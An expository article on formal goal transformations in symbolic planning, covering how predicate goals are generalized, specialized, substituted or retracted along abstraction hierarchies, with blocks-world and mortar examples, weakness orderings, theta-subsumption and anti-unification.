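# Generalizing, specializing, substituting and retracting goals: formal definitions over predicates and abstraction hierarchies

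## What is a predicate goal, and what kinds of hierarchy can it be moved along?

Symbolic planning is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program receives an explicit, logical description of the current state of the world, a set of possible actions and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that achieves the goal. A predicate goal is a condition on states of the world, expressed as one or more predicates applied to objects. For example, on(A,B) is the condition that block A sits on block B. A planning agent is a program that plans for such a goal and then acts.

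A predicate goal has parts that a program can change one at a time, although most planning research treats the goal as fixed. The program can replace the predicate with a less demanding one, substitute a different object, or remove a condition. A goal transformation is an operation that takes a goal and returns a goal. Computing the new goal is usually easy, but it is harder to tell whether that goal is any good. The old plan may not work for it, it may not serve the original goal's purpose, and the agent may have no reason to prefer it to some other fallback.

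### States, actions and plans

The standard teaching example in planning is the blocks world, which has a table, a few blocks and a hand that moves one block at a time. A predicate such as clear or on names a property or a relation. Applied to particular objects it yields a ground atom, where "ground" means that no variables remain: on(A,B) is ground and on(x,B) is not. A state is a finite set of ground atoms, namely the ones that are true at that moment. With four blocks side by side on the table, the state is

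{on-table(A), on-table(B), on-table(C), on-table(D), clear(A), clear(B), clear(C), clear(D), hand-empty}.

By the usual convention, any atom missing from the set is false. The set has no atom for A being on B, so A is not on B in this state.

An action has preconditions and effects. The preconditions of pickup(A) are on-table(A), clear(A) and hand-empty. Its effects make holding(A) true and those three atoms false. The agent can then perform stack(A,D), which requires holding(A) and clear(D) and makes on(A,D) true. An agent can execute an action in a state only if the state satisfies the preconditions, and a transition function, γ, gives the resulting state, γ(s, a) = s′. The states, the actions and γ make up a planning domain, Σ = (S, A, γ). This model is deliberately simple, and according to the *Lecture slides for Acting, Planning, and Learning*, most real environments do not meet its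 assumptions, but the resulting prediction errors are acceptable if they are infrequent and have no severe consequences.

A goal is a conjunction of literals, where a literal is an atom or the negation of one. A state s satisfies a goal g (written s ⊨ g) when every non-negated atom in g is in s and no negated atom in g is in s. Many planners don't use negated atoms in goals. *Satisficing and Optimal Generalised Planning via Goal Regression (Extended Version)* (2025) treats the goal as a set of atoms, which is equivalent to a conjunction, so {on(A,D), on(C,A)} means that A is on D and C is on A. It also has a notation for replacing a problem's starting state and goal while keeping its domain and objects.

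A goal can be a single goal state or a condition, which usually holds in many states. Aha (2018), in *Goal Reasoning*, summarizes the classical planning problem with the goal as one member of the set of states. That is enough when the agent only has to reach the goal, but an agent cannot loosen a complete state and can only replace it with a different one. A condition can be loosened or tightened by removing or adding atoms. For example, four blocks can stand on a table in 73 arrangements, counting every way of piling them up with the hand empty, and on(A,D) is true in 13 of them. Adding on(C,A) leaves 3, and adding on(B,C) as well leaves a single tower. Removing an atom increases the number again, and goal transformations rely on this flexibility.

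A plan is a sequence of actions. It solves the problem (Σ, s₀, g) if the agent can execute each action in turn, starting from the initial state s₀, and the last state satisfies g. Dannenhauer, Brown and colleagues open *MIDCA, Version 1.4*, the manual for an agent architecture, with a very simple example. Two chickens stand by a road, the goal is onleft(clucky), and the plan is the single action crossleft. Once the state satisfies the goal, the program removes the goal from the agenda.

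A plain predicate goal refers to states, has no conditions attached, and counts as achieved if it holds when the plan ends. Aha, adapting an older taxonomy, also allows for goals that refer to actions, last over a stretch of time, or depend on a belief or another goal.

### A tower of four blocks and one piece of mortar

Now add a resource to the blocks world. The agent can stack a block dry, which makes on(x,y) true, or it can use up a piece of mortar and cement the block in place, which makes stable-on(x,y) true. Its goal is a cemented tower:

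g = {stable-on(A,D), stable-on(C,A), stable-on(B,C)}.

The tower consists of blocks D, A, C and B, from bottom to top. It has three joints, one for each goal atom, and each joint needs one piece of mortar. With three pieces, the plan is short: pick up A and cement it to D, pick up C and cement it to A, then pick up B and cement it to C. But only one piece is available, perhaps because another agent took the other two after planning started.

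No action makes mortar, and the agent's one piece can hold only one joint at a time, so at most one of the three stable-on atoms can be true, whichever joint the agent chooses. A classical planner should therefore report that no plan exists. The agent could easily build a dry tower in the right order, or a tower with one cemented joint and two dry ones, but neither satisfies g. Satisfaction has no degrees, so a tower with one of its three joints cemented fails in the same way as four blocks scattered on the table.

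In the original example, each block in a tower earns one point and each mortared joint earns an extra point, so the full tower is worth seven points and the tower with a single mortared joint is worth five. An agent that keeps g, finds no plan and does nothing earns zero.

The example also assumes that a block which is stably on another block is on it. A state is only a set of atoms, so it can contain stable-on(A,D) without containing on(A,D), and a perfectly cemented tower would then wrongly fail the goal on(A,D). A designer can prevent this by having the cementing action add both atoms, or by giving the program a general rule, "whatever is stably on something is on it", to apply whenever it checks a goal. Rules of this kind make up the background theory, the general facts that hold in every state.

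### How goals came to be movable

In the classical formulation, as Aha describes it, nobody monitors the plan's execution and the agent cannot change g. Aha calls the study of agents that can change g "goal reasoning", and he dates the topic back several decades under various names. The work that produced the operations on predicates and arguments began in the late 1990s with Michael Cox and Manuela Veloso.

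Part of the motivation came from how human users state goals. *Controlling for Unexpected Goals when Planning in a Mixed-Initiative Setting* (Cox and Veloso, 1997) deals with goals that people give a planner but its designers did not foresee. People state goals as actions, mix subgoals with top-level goals, and vary considerably in how abstract or specific they are. This variation in abstraction suggests that goals belong to different levels of a hierarchy.

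The other reason for transforming goals was change in the world. Cox and Veloso (1998) argued in *Goal Transformations in Continuous Planning* that when a planner's surroundings keep changing, it must often modify its goals as well as refine its plan, which was the traditional response. They offered a detailed taxonomy of goal transformations, with particular attention to changes in resources, and extended a planner to select suitable transformations automatically and then solve the transformed problem. Such a planner must first detect that something relevant has changed. In *Rationale-Based Monitoring for Planning in Dynamic Environments*, Veloso, Pollack and Cox (1998) proposed monitoring only those features of the world that figure in the reasons for the plan. In the tower example, the planner would monitor the supply of mortar but not the colour of the table.

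Cox and Zhang (2007), in *Mixed-Initiative Goal Manipulation*, put the operations into people's hands. Instead of presenting planning to the user as a search through actions, their interface let users steer goals around a visual representation of the domain, assign resources to them and shift them along various dimensions when conditions changed. They compared users under both models of planning, and many did better when they moved goals. (That is evidence about the interface, of course. It does not bear on whether a program should change goals without asking.)

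In 2016 and 2017, Cox's group formally defined the operations, with explicit preconditions and results, and ran goal change in MIDCA, the Metacognitive Integrated Dual-Cycle Architecture. MIDCA has one reasoning cycle for acting in the world and another for monitoring the agent's own reasoning. The mortar tower example comes from these experiments. In it, the planning step returns no plan, the monitoring cycle detects the failure, and the agent changes the goal. Dannenhauer and colleagues list goal change among the new features of MIDCA 1.4, but describe the monitoring level as in early development, with simple, hand-engineered methods for explaining a failure and generating a goal in response.

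In Aha's restatement of Cox's formal model, a function takes the current state and goal and returns a possibly new goal, which it builds by applying a sequence of transformations. Aha notes that an agent wouldn't need this if its designer could list in advance which goal to pursue in every situation it might meet, because the agent could then look up the goal. The model is of interest in environments too complex for such a list. Researchers still work on the problem with symbolic planners. *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026) uses a single planning method, which breaks large tasks into smaller ones, both to form goals and to reformulate them when execution goes wrong.

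### Four structures for moving a goal

To change a goal into a similar one, an agent needs a way to tell which goals are similar. The 2016 definitions use four kinds of structure for this.

An abstraction hierarchy is a tree or lattice in which each item is a special case of the item above it. Predicates can form a predicate hierarchy, in which stable-on sits under on, and on might sit under touching. Object classes can form a type hierarchy, with truck under vehicle. An agent short of mortar can move its goal up the predicate hierarchy from stable-on(A,D) to on(A,D). An agent whose goal is to get a truck to the depot, but who has no working truck, can move the goal up the type hierarchy and settle for getting a vehicle there.

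An enumerated set is a list of values in a fixed order. Suppose mortar comes in three grades, weak, medium and strong, and the goal atom is bond(A,D,strong). The agent could step down to bond(A,D,medium). This step does not move the goal up an abstraction hierarchy, because the set only orders its values, and a medium bond is not a more general kind of strong bond.

A number line also gives the distances between values. An agent that cannot achieve height(tower,10) can lower the height to 9 or to 4, and the second change is six times as large as the first. With the grades of mortar, the agent can count steps but cannot measure how much strength the mortar loses with each step.

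The remaining structure, called a partonomy, relates wholes to their parts. Block D is part of the tower, so an agent without enough paint for painted(tower) might move down to painted(D). But D is not a kind of tower, and what is true of a whole need not be true of its parts. The blocks in a fully painted tower are all painted, but no block in a tower four blocks high is itself four blocks high. Cox's group included partonomies among the structures a goal can move along, though their list of operations has no separate name for this move.

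All four structures are extra knowledge. The states, the actions and γ determine what can happen in the world, but they don't specify that stable-on belongs under on or that medium comes below strong. A designer defines these structures by hand, and can do so badly.

The vocabulary can mislead because its meanings vary. It goes back to Ryszard Michalski's theory of learning from the early 1990s, where concretion is the opposite of generalization, but in the list below concretion is the opposite of abstraction. Researchers on plan abstraction use "generalization" when the planning language stays the same and "abstraction" when it changes. For goals, generalization and abstraction differ only in which part of the goal moves along a hierarchy.

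- Generalization: move the goal's predicate up a predicate hierarchy, as from stable-on to on.
- Specialization: move the predicate down, as from on to stable-on.
- Abstraction: move an argument up a type hierarchy, as from truck to vehicle.
- Concretion: move an argument down a type hierarchy, as from vehicle to truck.
- Escalation: move an argument up an ordered set of values or a number line.
- Erosion: move an argument down an ordered set of values or a number line.
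- Substitution: replace a goal with an equivalent one.
- Sibling replacement: exchange a predicate, type or object for another under the same parent (a useful name, but not one on the 2016 list).
- Insertion: add a goal to those the agent must achieve.
- Retraction: remove a goal, or one conjunct of a goal.
- Identity: leave the goal as it is.

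## What makes one goal weaker than another?

Moving a goal up a hierarchy changes its wording, but whether the new goal is less demanding than the old one depends on which states satisfy each.

Let T be the background theory and let Sat(g) be the set of states that obey T and satisfy g. Goal h is at least as weak as goal g when

Sat(g) ⊆ Sat(h),

and h is weaker than g when the inclusion does not also hold in the other direction. In that case g is stronger than h. Logicians define much the same relation through entailment. Frisch and Page (1990), in *Generalization with Taxonomic Information*, call one sentence "B-weaker" than another when the other sentence, together with background information B, entails it.

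The tower example is small enough to count. If each joint can be either dry or cemented, the 73 arrangements of the four blocks become 361 states. The cemented tower g is satisfied in one of them. Loosening it step by step gives a chain of weaker goals:

| Goal | States that satisfy it |
| --- | --- |
| {stable-on(A,D), stable-on(C,A), stable-on(B,C)} | 1 |
| {stable-on(A,D), on(C,A), on(B,C)} | 4 |
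| {on(A,D), on(C,A), on(B,C)} | 8 |
| {on(A,D), on(C,A)} | 20 |
| {on(A,D)} | 74 |
| { } (the empty goal) | 361 |

The order depends on each set of states containing the one above it, and the counts only illustrate this. A goal with 74 states is weaker than a goal with 20 only if it covers all 20.

The chain depends on T. Without the rule that links stable-on to on, on(A,D) would no longer be weaker than stable-on(A,D).

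Sat(g) must also include states the agent cannot reach. With one piece of mortar, only 229 of the 361 states are possible, and none of them satisfies g. If the definition counted only those 229, Sat(g) would be empty. The empty set is a subset of every set, so every goal would be at least as weak as g, including the goal of putting D on top of B. The shortage of mortar does not belong in T because it is a fact about the agent's present situation, not a general law.

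### Equivalent goals, and bounds above and below

The relation "at least as weak as" is reflexive, because every set is a subset of itself, and transitive, because set inclusion is transitive. A relation with these two properties is called a preorder, or sometimes a quasi-order. It is not a partial order, because two different goals can each be at least as weak as the other. For example, the goals {stable-on(A,D)} and {stable-on(A,D), on(A,D)} contain different atoms, but the same 37 states satisfy both, so deleting on(A,D) from the longer goal does not weaken it.

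Nienhuys-Cheng and de Wolf (1996), in *Least Generalizations and Greatest Specializations of Sets of Clauses*, give the standard way to turn a relation like "at least as weak as" into a partial order. Two goals belong to the same equivalence class if each is at least as weak as the other, and classes are ordered by comparing any member of one with any member of the other. The weakest class contains the empty goal, which every state satisfies. The strongest class contains the impossible goals, such as {on(A,D), on(D,A)} if T rules out two blocks sitting on each other.

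If weaker goals are placed higher in the ordering, the conjunction of two goals g and h is their greatest lower bound. The states that satisfy "g and h" are Sat(g) ∩ Sat(h), and any goal at least as strong as both g and h is satisfied only by states in that intersection. The disjunction is their least upper bound, because the states that satisfy "g or h" are Sat(g) ∪ Sat(h), and any goal at least as weak as both is satisfied by every state in that union. This is easy to get backwards when goals are sets of atoms, because conjoining two goals takes the union of their atoms but the intersection of their states.

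An order in which every pair has a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound is a lattice. In a lattice of goals, h is at least as weak as g exactly when "g and h" is equivalent to g. Grov and Maclean (2013), in *Towards Automated Proof Strategy Generalisation*, use a lattice of this kind for theorem proving, where a goal is a conjecture still to be proved. They describe goals by features, such as the symbols a conjecture contains. They allow "or" inside a description, so the union of two descriptions is also a description. Their method uses these unions to turn one proof into a strategy for similar conjectures.

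Most planning goals are conjunctions of atoms with no "or", so the exact upper bound may not exist in the agent's language. Suppose the agent will accept A on D or A on C. That disjunction holds in 148 of the 361 states. If goals can contain variables, the agent could write on(A,x), meaning "A is on some object", but this also admits A on B and holds in 222 states. Frisch and Page deliberately give up some precision in the same way to speed up automated reasoning. They replace "Fred is 71 or 72" with "Fred's age is in the low seventies" so that the program doesn't have to reason through each case separately.

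### Goals that the order cannot rank

Each of the tower's three joints can have one of three settings in a goal: it must be cemented, it must exist but may be dry, or it isn't mentioned. This gives 27 goals, from g down to the empty goal. One goal is weaker than another if its setting is at least as loose at every joint and looser at one or more. Of the 351 pairs of goals, 162 are incomparable, meaning that neither goal is weaker than the other.

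For the agent with one piece of mortar, this is a practical problem. It can achieve 20 of the 27 goals, and three of those are as strong as possible:

- {stable-on(A,D), on(C,A), on(B,C)}
- {on(A,D), stable-on(C,A), on(B,C)}
- {on(A,D), on(C,A), stable-on(B,C)}

Each is weaker than g, and none is weaker than another. An agent that wants to keep as much of g as possible can use the order to rule out a completely dry tower, but not to decide which joint should get the mortar.

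### Weaker, easier and less valuable

A goal is easier than another, from a given state, if the agent can reach it in fewer actions. Let cost(s,g) be the number of actions in the shortest plan from state s to a state that satisfies g. If h is at least as weak as g, then cost(s,h) is never greater than cost(s,g), because a plan that ends in Sat(g) also ends in Sat(h). The two values can be equal even when h is strictly weaker than g.

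With four blocks on the table and three pieces of mortar, building a cemented tower takes six actions, and so does building a dry one. The dry tower is a weaker goal, but it is no easier unless the use of mortar counts toward difficulty. It is also worth less under the original example's scoring scheme, at four points rather than seven.

If C starts on B and the other two blocks start on the table, building the dry tower in the intended order (D, A, C, B from the bottom) still takes six actions, while building the reverse tower (B, C, A, D) takes four. Both are worth four points. The reverse tower is easier and no less valuable, but it isn't a weaker goal, because no state satisfies both goals. An agent that switched to it would be replacing its goal with an incompatible one, even if the score made the switch look sensible.

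A weaker goal can also be just as valuable. The goal {on(w,x), on(x,y), on(y,z)} requires a tower of four blocks in any order. It holds in 192 states, whereas the intended dry tower holds in 8. Reaching it takes four actions from the same start, and every state that satisfies it is worth at least four points.

Whether a weaker goal is less valuable depends on how the agent values a set of states, because points belong to states and a goal is usually satisfied by many of them. If the agent values a goal by the worst state that satisfies it, weakening the goal can lower its value or leave it unchanged, but never raise it. If the agent uses the best such state instead, weakening the goal can raise its value or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. For example, the best state for on(A,D) is worth seven points, because the complete cemented tower also satisfies that goal.

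### Testing for weakness without listing states

Counting states works for four blocks, but ten blocks have about 59 million arrangements, so programs compare the text of goals instead.

The simplest way to weaken a goal is to drop conjuncts. If every atom of h is also an atom of g, then h is at least as weak as g. Yernaux and Vanhoof (2019), in *Anti-unification in Constraint Logic Programming*, base a generality order on this idea. Their goals are queries to a logic program, written as unordered sets of atoms and constraints. One goal is more general than another if renaming variables makes it a subset of the other. They prove that this relation is a preorder and that the more general goal has at least as many solutions.

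Yernaux and Vanhoof do not allow a renaming to split one variable into two. Under their order, {X > 2, X < 10} can be generalized to {A > 2} or {A < 10}, but not to {A > 2, B < 10}. That last goal is also weaker than the original, since any number between 2 and 10 can serve as both A and B. They exclude it because it loses the link between the two constraints, and keeping that link is reasonable when comparing pieces of code. Their order therefore deliberately leaves out some weaker goals.

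Replacing a constant with a variable is the other basic move. If C is on D, then something is on D, so on(x,D) is weaker than on(C,D). Theta-subsumption, which Gordon Plotkin introduced around 1970, combines the two moves. A substitution θ assigns a term to each variable, and h subsumes g when some θ makes

hθ ⊆ g.

Let g be the dry tower, and let h = {on(x,A), on(A,y)}, which means "A is somewhere in the middle of a stack". Substituting C for x and D for y turns h into {on(C,A), on(A,D)}. Both atoms are in g, so h is at least as weak as g.

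Plotkin's test comes from inductive logic programming, a branch of machine learning that learns logical rules from examples. The direction is reversed there because the rules are clauses, in which a variable means "every object", so a more general clause is logically stronger: "everything is on D" implies "C is on D". In a goal, a variable means "some object", so the more general goal is weaker. Frisch and Page prove a theorem for each reading. For single atoms with typed variables, given a theory about those types, the substitution order matches entailment exactly, with the general atom entailing the specific one under "every" and the specific atom entailing the general one under "some".

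Theta-subsumption detects every case where h is at least as weak as g if T is empty, g is ground and neither goal contains negated atoms. The state that contains only the atoms of g satisfies g, so if h is at least as weak as g, that state must satisfy h too. Some choice of objects for the variables of h therefore turns every atom of h into an atom of g, which is the condition for theta-subsumption.

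With clauses, the test can fail even without a background theory. Muggleton and De Raedt (1994), in *Inductive Logic Programming*, repeat Plotkin's example of the rule "if x has property p, then f(x) has p". Applying it twice yields "if x has p, then f(f(x)) has p", but no substitution turns the first rule into part of the second. This failure occurs only when a rule's conclusion can satisfy its own condition. A conjunction of plain atoms has no conditions, so when the test fails for planning goals, the cause is different.

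The background theory T can make one goal weaker than another. For example, on(A,D) is weaker than stable-on(A,D), but theta-subsumption does not detect this because no substitution changes one predicate into another. The proof above fails here at its first step because T does not permit a state that contains only stable-on(A,D).

Negated atoms are another source. Suppose the goal is

{on(C,A), on(A,D), painted(C), not painted(D)}.

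Any state that satisfies the original goal has a painted block directly on an unpainted one. If A is painted, the pair is A on D, and if A is unpainted, it is C on A. So {on(x,y), painted(x), not painted(y)} is a weaker goal. But the original goal doesn't specify whether A is painted, and no single substitution for x and y covers both cases.

A program can handle the stable-on case by including T in the test. Plotkin extended his test to subsumption relative to a theory, and Wray Buntine, in *Generalized subsumption and its applications to induction and redundancy* (1988), developed a version for definite clauses, which are rules of the form "if these atoms hold, then that atom holds". For goals, the program adds to g every atom that follows from it under T, then runs theta-subsumption on the enlarged goal. For example, it enlarges {stable-on(A,D)} to {stable-on(A,D), on(A,D)}, and on(A,D)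 now passes the test. If T contains only definite rules, the enlarged goal is itself a state that T permits, so the earlier proof still works and the test is exact for goals without negation. A rule with "or" in its conclusion would bring back the painted-block problem.

According to *Inductive logic programming at 30* (2020), theta-subsumption is decidable but NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every case. Nienhuys-Cheng and de Wolf note that full implication between clauses is undecidable in general, but show that it becomes decidable when the premises contain no function symbols. Classical planning goals normally contain no function symbols, and a tower of four blocks is small enough for any of these methods to handle easily.

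### Computing a least general generalization

An agent with two acceptable goals may want a single goal that covers both and is no looser than necessary. Anti-unification, the syntactic method for this, keeps what two expressions have in common and puts variables where they differ. A least general generalization is a common generalization that is at least as specific as every other one. For simple expressions it always exists, and Cerna and Kutsia (2023) note in *Anti-unification and Generalization* that it is unique apart from the names of its variables.

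Let the two goals be

g₁ = {on(A,D), on(C,A)} and g₂ = {on(B,D), on(C,B)}.

Both goals put C at the top of a three-block stack, with D at the bottom and either A or B in the middle. Muggleton and De Raedt's method pairs every atom of one set with every atom of the other. It keeps arguments that match and replaces those that differ with a variable, using the same variable whenever the same pair of arguments recurs.

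1. Pair on(A,D) with on(B,D). A and B differ, so write x for the pair A/B. D stays. The result is on(x,D).
2. Pair on(A,D) with on(C,B). Both arguments differ, and both pairs are new. The result is on(y,z).
3. Pair on(C,A) with on(B,D). Again both pairs are new, because C/B is not the same pair as A/B. The result is on(u,v).
4. Pair on(C,A) with on(C,B). C stays. The pair A/B has already appeared, so x returns. The result is on(C,x).

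Together these give {on(x,D), on(y,z), on(u,v), on(C,x)}. Two of the atoms are redundant, since on(y,z) and on(u,v) hold whenever anything is on anything. What remains is

{on(x,D), on(C,x)},

or "C is on something that is on D". Mapping x to A gives g₁, and mapping x to B gives g₂.

Reusing x in step 4 requires the block on D to be the same block that is under C. A program that picked a fresh variable each time would produce {on(x,D), on(C,w)}, "something is on D and C is on something". Ignoring mortar, 25 of the 73 arrangements satisfy that goal, and only 6 satisfy the correct one. Those 6 are exactly the arrangements that satisfy g₁ or g₂, because with four blocks only A or B can be between D and C. With a fifth block, E, the correct generalization allows E there too, so it holds in 39 arrangements, while the disjunction of g₁ and g₂ holds in 26. The generalization can be weaker than the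 disjunction because "least general" means least general among the goals the language can express.

Plain anti-unification finds nothing in common between stable-on(A,D) and on(B,D), because the predicates differ. If the program first uses background theory to add on(A,D) to the stable-on goal, it finds on(x,D). The method also treats argument order as significant without a rule to the contrary. From touching(A,D) and touching(D,C), it produces touching(x,y), "two things touch". A better answer is "something touches D", because touching is symmetric.

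If such equalities are built into the method, there may no longer be a unique least generalization. According to Cerna and Kutsia's survey, there may be one, several, or infinitely many that are mutually incomparable, or no suitable set of them, depending on the equations. Types can have a similar effect. In an example from Frisch and Page, Clyde and Jumbo are both elephants and circus animals, and both eat peanuts. "Some elephant eats peanuts" and "some circus animal eats peanuts" are each as specific as a single typed atom covering both animals can be, and neither is weaker than the other.

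This problem is less severe for planning goals, because a domain with finitely many objects has finitely many states, and so finitely many classes of equivalent goals. If the language allows conjunctions, the agent can form the strongest common weakening of two goals by conjoining all their common weakenings, though this makes the goal longer. In the elephant example, it could conjoin the two sentences. Yernaux and Vanhoof, who don't allow variables to split, get several incomparable answers and show that finding the largest is NP-complete. They therefore offer a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a good answer, but not necessarily the largest.

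### Goals laid over a state-transition system

The order compares goals but doesn't define how to move from one to another. Cardona-Rivera, Gardone and colleagues (2022) provide a way to do this in *Re-examining the Planning Basis of Goal-driven Autonomy Problems*. They wanted the smallest change to classical planning that would let an agent change its goal during execution. Their test case was an adventure game with a finite, predictable world. A classical planner could nearly play it, except that characters keep giving the player new quests.

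In their formulation a goal g picks out the family of states {s ∈ S | s ⊨ g}, which is Sat(g) without a background theory. Goals lie over the planning domain as overlapping regions, each of which can contain any number of states. A goal-transition system is then a tuple

Θ = ⟨Σ, G, R, β⟩,

where Σ is the ordinary state-transition system, G is a collection of such regions, R is a set of goal refinements and β is a goal-transition function. A refinement looks like a planning action. It has preconditions, atoms to add and atoms to delete, but it edits the goal and leaves the world alone:

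β(g, r, s) = (g \ DEL(r)) ∪ ADD(r) if the preconditions hold, and g otherwise.

In the mortar example, a refinement could have the preconditions stable-on(C,A) and short-of-mortar, delete stable-on(C,A) and add on(C,A). Applied to the cemented tower, it produces {stable-on(A,D), on(C,A), stable-on(B,C)}, and Sat grows from one state to two. A similar refinement for B and C raises the number of states to four, and the agent can achieve the resulting goal with its one piece of mortar.

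A refinement in this system need not make a goal stronger or weaker, despite its name. It can delete all of g and add any other goal g′, which is how Cardona-Rivera and colleagues represent goal change in general, so replacing the tower with on(D,B) is as well-formed as relaxing one joint. Cardona-Rivera and colleagues do not order their regions by inclusion, and they leave algorithms for choosing refinements to later work.

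A refinement always returns a goal at least as weak as g if all the atoms it deletes are in g and those atoms, together with T, entail everything it adds. This is because each surviving atom was already in g, and each added atom follows from T and atoms that were in g. A designer can check the entailment once for each refinement, before the agent runs, without listing any states.

The condition about the deleted atoms needs care because β checks preconditions against the atoms of the goal and the current state combined. Suppose the agent's goal is only {stable-on(A,D)}, but C is already cemented to A. The precondition stable-on(C,A) holds because of the state, so the refinement has nothing to delete from the goal but still adds on(C,A). It returns {stable-on(A,D), on(C,A)}, which is stronger than the original goal. A designer who wants a refinement that only weakens goals should check the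 atoms it deletes against the goal alone, and use the state for conditions such as the supply of mortar.

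## How are generalization and specialization of a goal's predicate defined?

The refinements just described require a designer to write out which atoms each change deletes and adds. The definitions Cox's group published in 2016 require less of this work. Generalization is a single operation that applies to any two-place predicate in the hierarchy, because it looks up the replacement predicate instead of storing it. Cox, Dannenhauer and Kondrakunta (2017), in *Goal Operations for Cognitive Systems*, kept these definitions essentially unchanged and included them in a broader list of things an agent does with goals, such as selecting one to pursue or delegating one to another agent.

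### The parts of a transformation

A goal transformation δ is a function from goals to goals. The definitions write it as a tuple with four parts:

δ = (head(δ), parameter(δ), pre(δ), res(δ)).

The head is the operation's name, and the parameter is the pattern that the current goal must match. The set pre(δ) contains the preconditions, and res(δ) is the resulting goal.

This format resembles a planning operator, which has a head, preconditions and effects. But an action's effects list only what changes, and the rest of the state carries over. The result of a transformation, res(δ), is the whole new goal, so anything in the old goal that it omits is dropped. This affects the tower goal, which has more than one atom, but not a goal with a single atom.

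The simplest transformation is the identity, (identity, g, {true}, g). Its only precondition always holds, and it returns g unchanged. It lets the agent represent the decision to keep a goal as it is.

Insertion, written δ*() = g, fits the format less well because it takes no goal as input, so it is not strictly a function from goals to goals. It also takes no state as input, although the new goal is supposed to be a response to the state. For example, if a block catches fire, the agent needs the goal of putting out that fire. Insertion is a special case in these definitions, and its details are in a companion paper.

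### How the agent selects and applies transformations

Let Δ be the set of transformations available to the agent. A function β takes the current state s and the current goal g and returns a goal, which may be the same one. (The previous section used the letter β for a function that receives a refinement as an input. Cox's β has to find its own transformations.)

To find them, β calls a second function, choose, which works through Δ in order:

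1. If no transformations are left, return the empty sequence.
2. Otherwise, take the first one and check its preconditions.
3. If they all hold, put it in front of whatever choose returns for the rest of Δ. If not, leave it out and continue with the rest.

β then reverses this sequence and applies the transformations one after another, which gives δₘ(… δ₂(δ₁(g))). It replaces g with the result on the agenda, which is the collection of all the agent's goals, and returns the result.

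Suppose the goal is stable-on(A,D), the mortar has run out, and Δ contains generalization, specialization and the identity, in that order. The preconditions of generalization hold, as the next subsection shows. Those of specialization fail because no predicate is below stable-on in the hierarchy. The identity's preconditions always hold. So choose returns ⟨generalization, identity⟩, and β reverses this sequence, applies the identity and then generalization, and returns on(A,D).

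The reversal in β looks like a mistake, because choose already preserves the order of Δ by putting each applicable transformation in front of the later ones. According to the notes on both versions of the table, β needs the reversal because choose inverts the order. In fact the reversal inverts it, so the last applicable transformation in Δ acts first. This is harmless with the identity, but a designer who lists transformations in a preferred order will get the opposite order.

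A more serious problem is that choose returns every transformation whose preconditions hold, and β applies them all. Suppose a designer adds a retraction operation to Δ that also requires a shortage of mortar. When the mortar runs out, the preconditions of both generalization and retraction hold. If β applies generalization first, the goal becomes on(A,D), and retraction then removes it. If β applies retraction first, generalization receives an empty goal, which doesn't match its parameter. Either way, the agent doesn't get the dry joint that the designer presumably wanted.

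The second case can arise because choose checks all the preconditions against the original goal. An earlier transformation may then change the goal so that a later one's preconditions no longer hold. A safer β would apply one transformation at a time, recheck the preconditions on each new goal, and stop when there is no reason to continue. It would also need a rule for choosing between transformations that apply at the same time. Cox's group left a fuller selection algorithm to future research.

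*Agent Goal Management Using Goal Operations* (Kondrakunta, Gogineni and Cox, 2022) addresses part of this problem with a procedure for cases in which an unexpected event makes several goal operations possible at once. The procedure rates the event's harm as high or low, ranks goals by type (crisis goals first, then self-preservation, then ordinary achievement) and estimates whether the agent has enough resources for more than 85% of its goals. It then uses an ordered list of rules to select an operation. If the harm is high and resources are sufficient, for example, the agent formulates a new goal in response to the event. The rules can be used to choose between changing a goal and selecting another one, but not between generalizing a goal and abandoning it, because the paper classifies both as goal change.

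Insertion raises a separate difficulty. When choose returns an insertion, β sets it aside, applies the other transformations, and adds the new goal to the agenda as a separate item. But β returns the conjunction of the two goals, which may be impossible even when a planner could achieve them one after the other. This happens if the current goal is the dry tower and the new goal is on(D,B), since B is at the top of the tower and D is at the bottom.

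### The preconditions of generalization and specialization

The formal definitions treat predicates as classes in a class hierarchy, CL. Each class is a record with a name, a superclass and a list of attributes. The root class has ⊤ as its superclass, which means that no real class lies above it. L_C is the set of leaf classes, which have no subclasses. The two definitions are as follows, with the symbols slightly tidied.

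| Part | Generalization | Specialization |
| --- | --- | --- |
| parameter | g = p(obj₁, obj₂) | g = p(obj₁, obj₂) |
| pre₁ | p is in CL, and obj₁ and obj₂ are in Objs | p is in CL, and obj₁ and obj₂ are in Objs |
| pre₂ | some p′ in CL is the superclass of p, and p′ ≠ ⊤ | some p′ in CL has p as its superclass, and p′ ∉ L_C |
| pre₃ | limitedResourcesForGoal(s, g) | surplusResourcesForGoal(s, g) |
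| res | p′(obj₁, obj₂) | p′(obj₁, obj₂) |

Suppose the goal is stable-on(A,D) and the hierarchy has touching at the root, on below it, and stable-on below on. The first precondition for generalization holds because stable-on is in the hierarchy and A and D are known objects. The second holds because the superclass of stable-on is on, which is a real class. The third holds if another agent has taken the last of the mortar. Generalization then changes the goal to on(A,D), keeping the same arguments.

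This can happen after the agent has started work. If it has executed the first k actions of its plan π, the definitions write the change as

β(γ(s₀, π[1..k]), stable-on(A,D)) → on(A,D),

where γ(s₀, π[1..k]) is the state those actions have produced. A further function, φ, takes that state, the new goal and the old plan and returns a plan for the new goal.

A second generalization would give touching(A,D), and the first two preconditions allow it. The third should stop it, because on(A,D) needs no mortar, so the agent no longer has a shortage. How well this works depends on how the designer programs limitedResourcesForGoal, since the definitions give only its name and inputs. The function must determine which resources each goal consumes, how many the agent has, and whether other goals need them. The 85% test of Kondrakunta and colleagues is more explicit, but it covers all of an agent's goals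 together, so it cannot identify which goal has to change.

The third precondition tests whether the agent lacks the resources for the old goal, but no precondition tests whether the agent can achieve the new one. If the mortar and block D are both gone, generalization still returns on(A,D), and the planner fails again.

Generalization and specialization are also limited to predicates with exactly two arguments, so they cannot change painted(C) or bond(A,D,strong), and the parent must take the same two arguments as the child. Each class has only one superclass, so the predicate hierarchy must be a tree. In a lattice, stable-on could have both on and attached-to as parents, and the definition would not specify which one replaces it.

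### What an edge in the hierarchy has to mean

Nothing in the table guarantees that generalization produces a weaker goal. The second precondition checks only that one predicate is below another in the abstraction hierarchy. Whether the states that satisfy the lower predicate also satisfy the higher one depends on the background theory T.

Suppose a designer places `glued-to` below `on` in the predicate hierarchy, thinking of blocks glued into a tower. Generalization then turns `glued-to(A,D)` into `on(A,D)`. But if A and D are side by side with glue between them, they satisfy the old goal and not the new one, so the generalized goal is not weaker than the original.

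An edge from p up to p′ is safe if T entails the axiom

for all x and y, if p(x,y) then p′(x,y).

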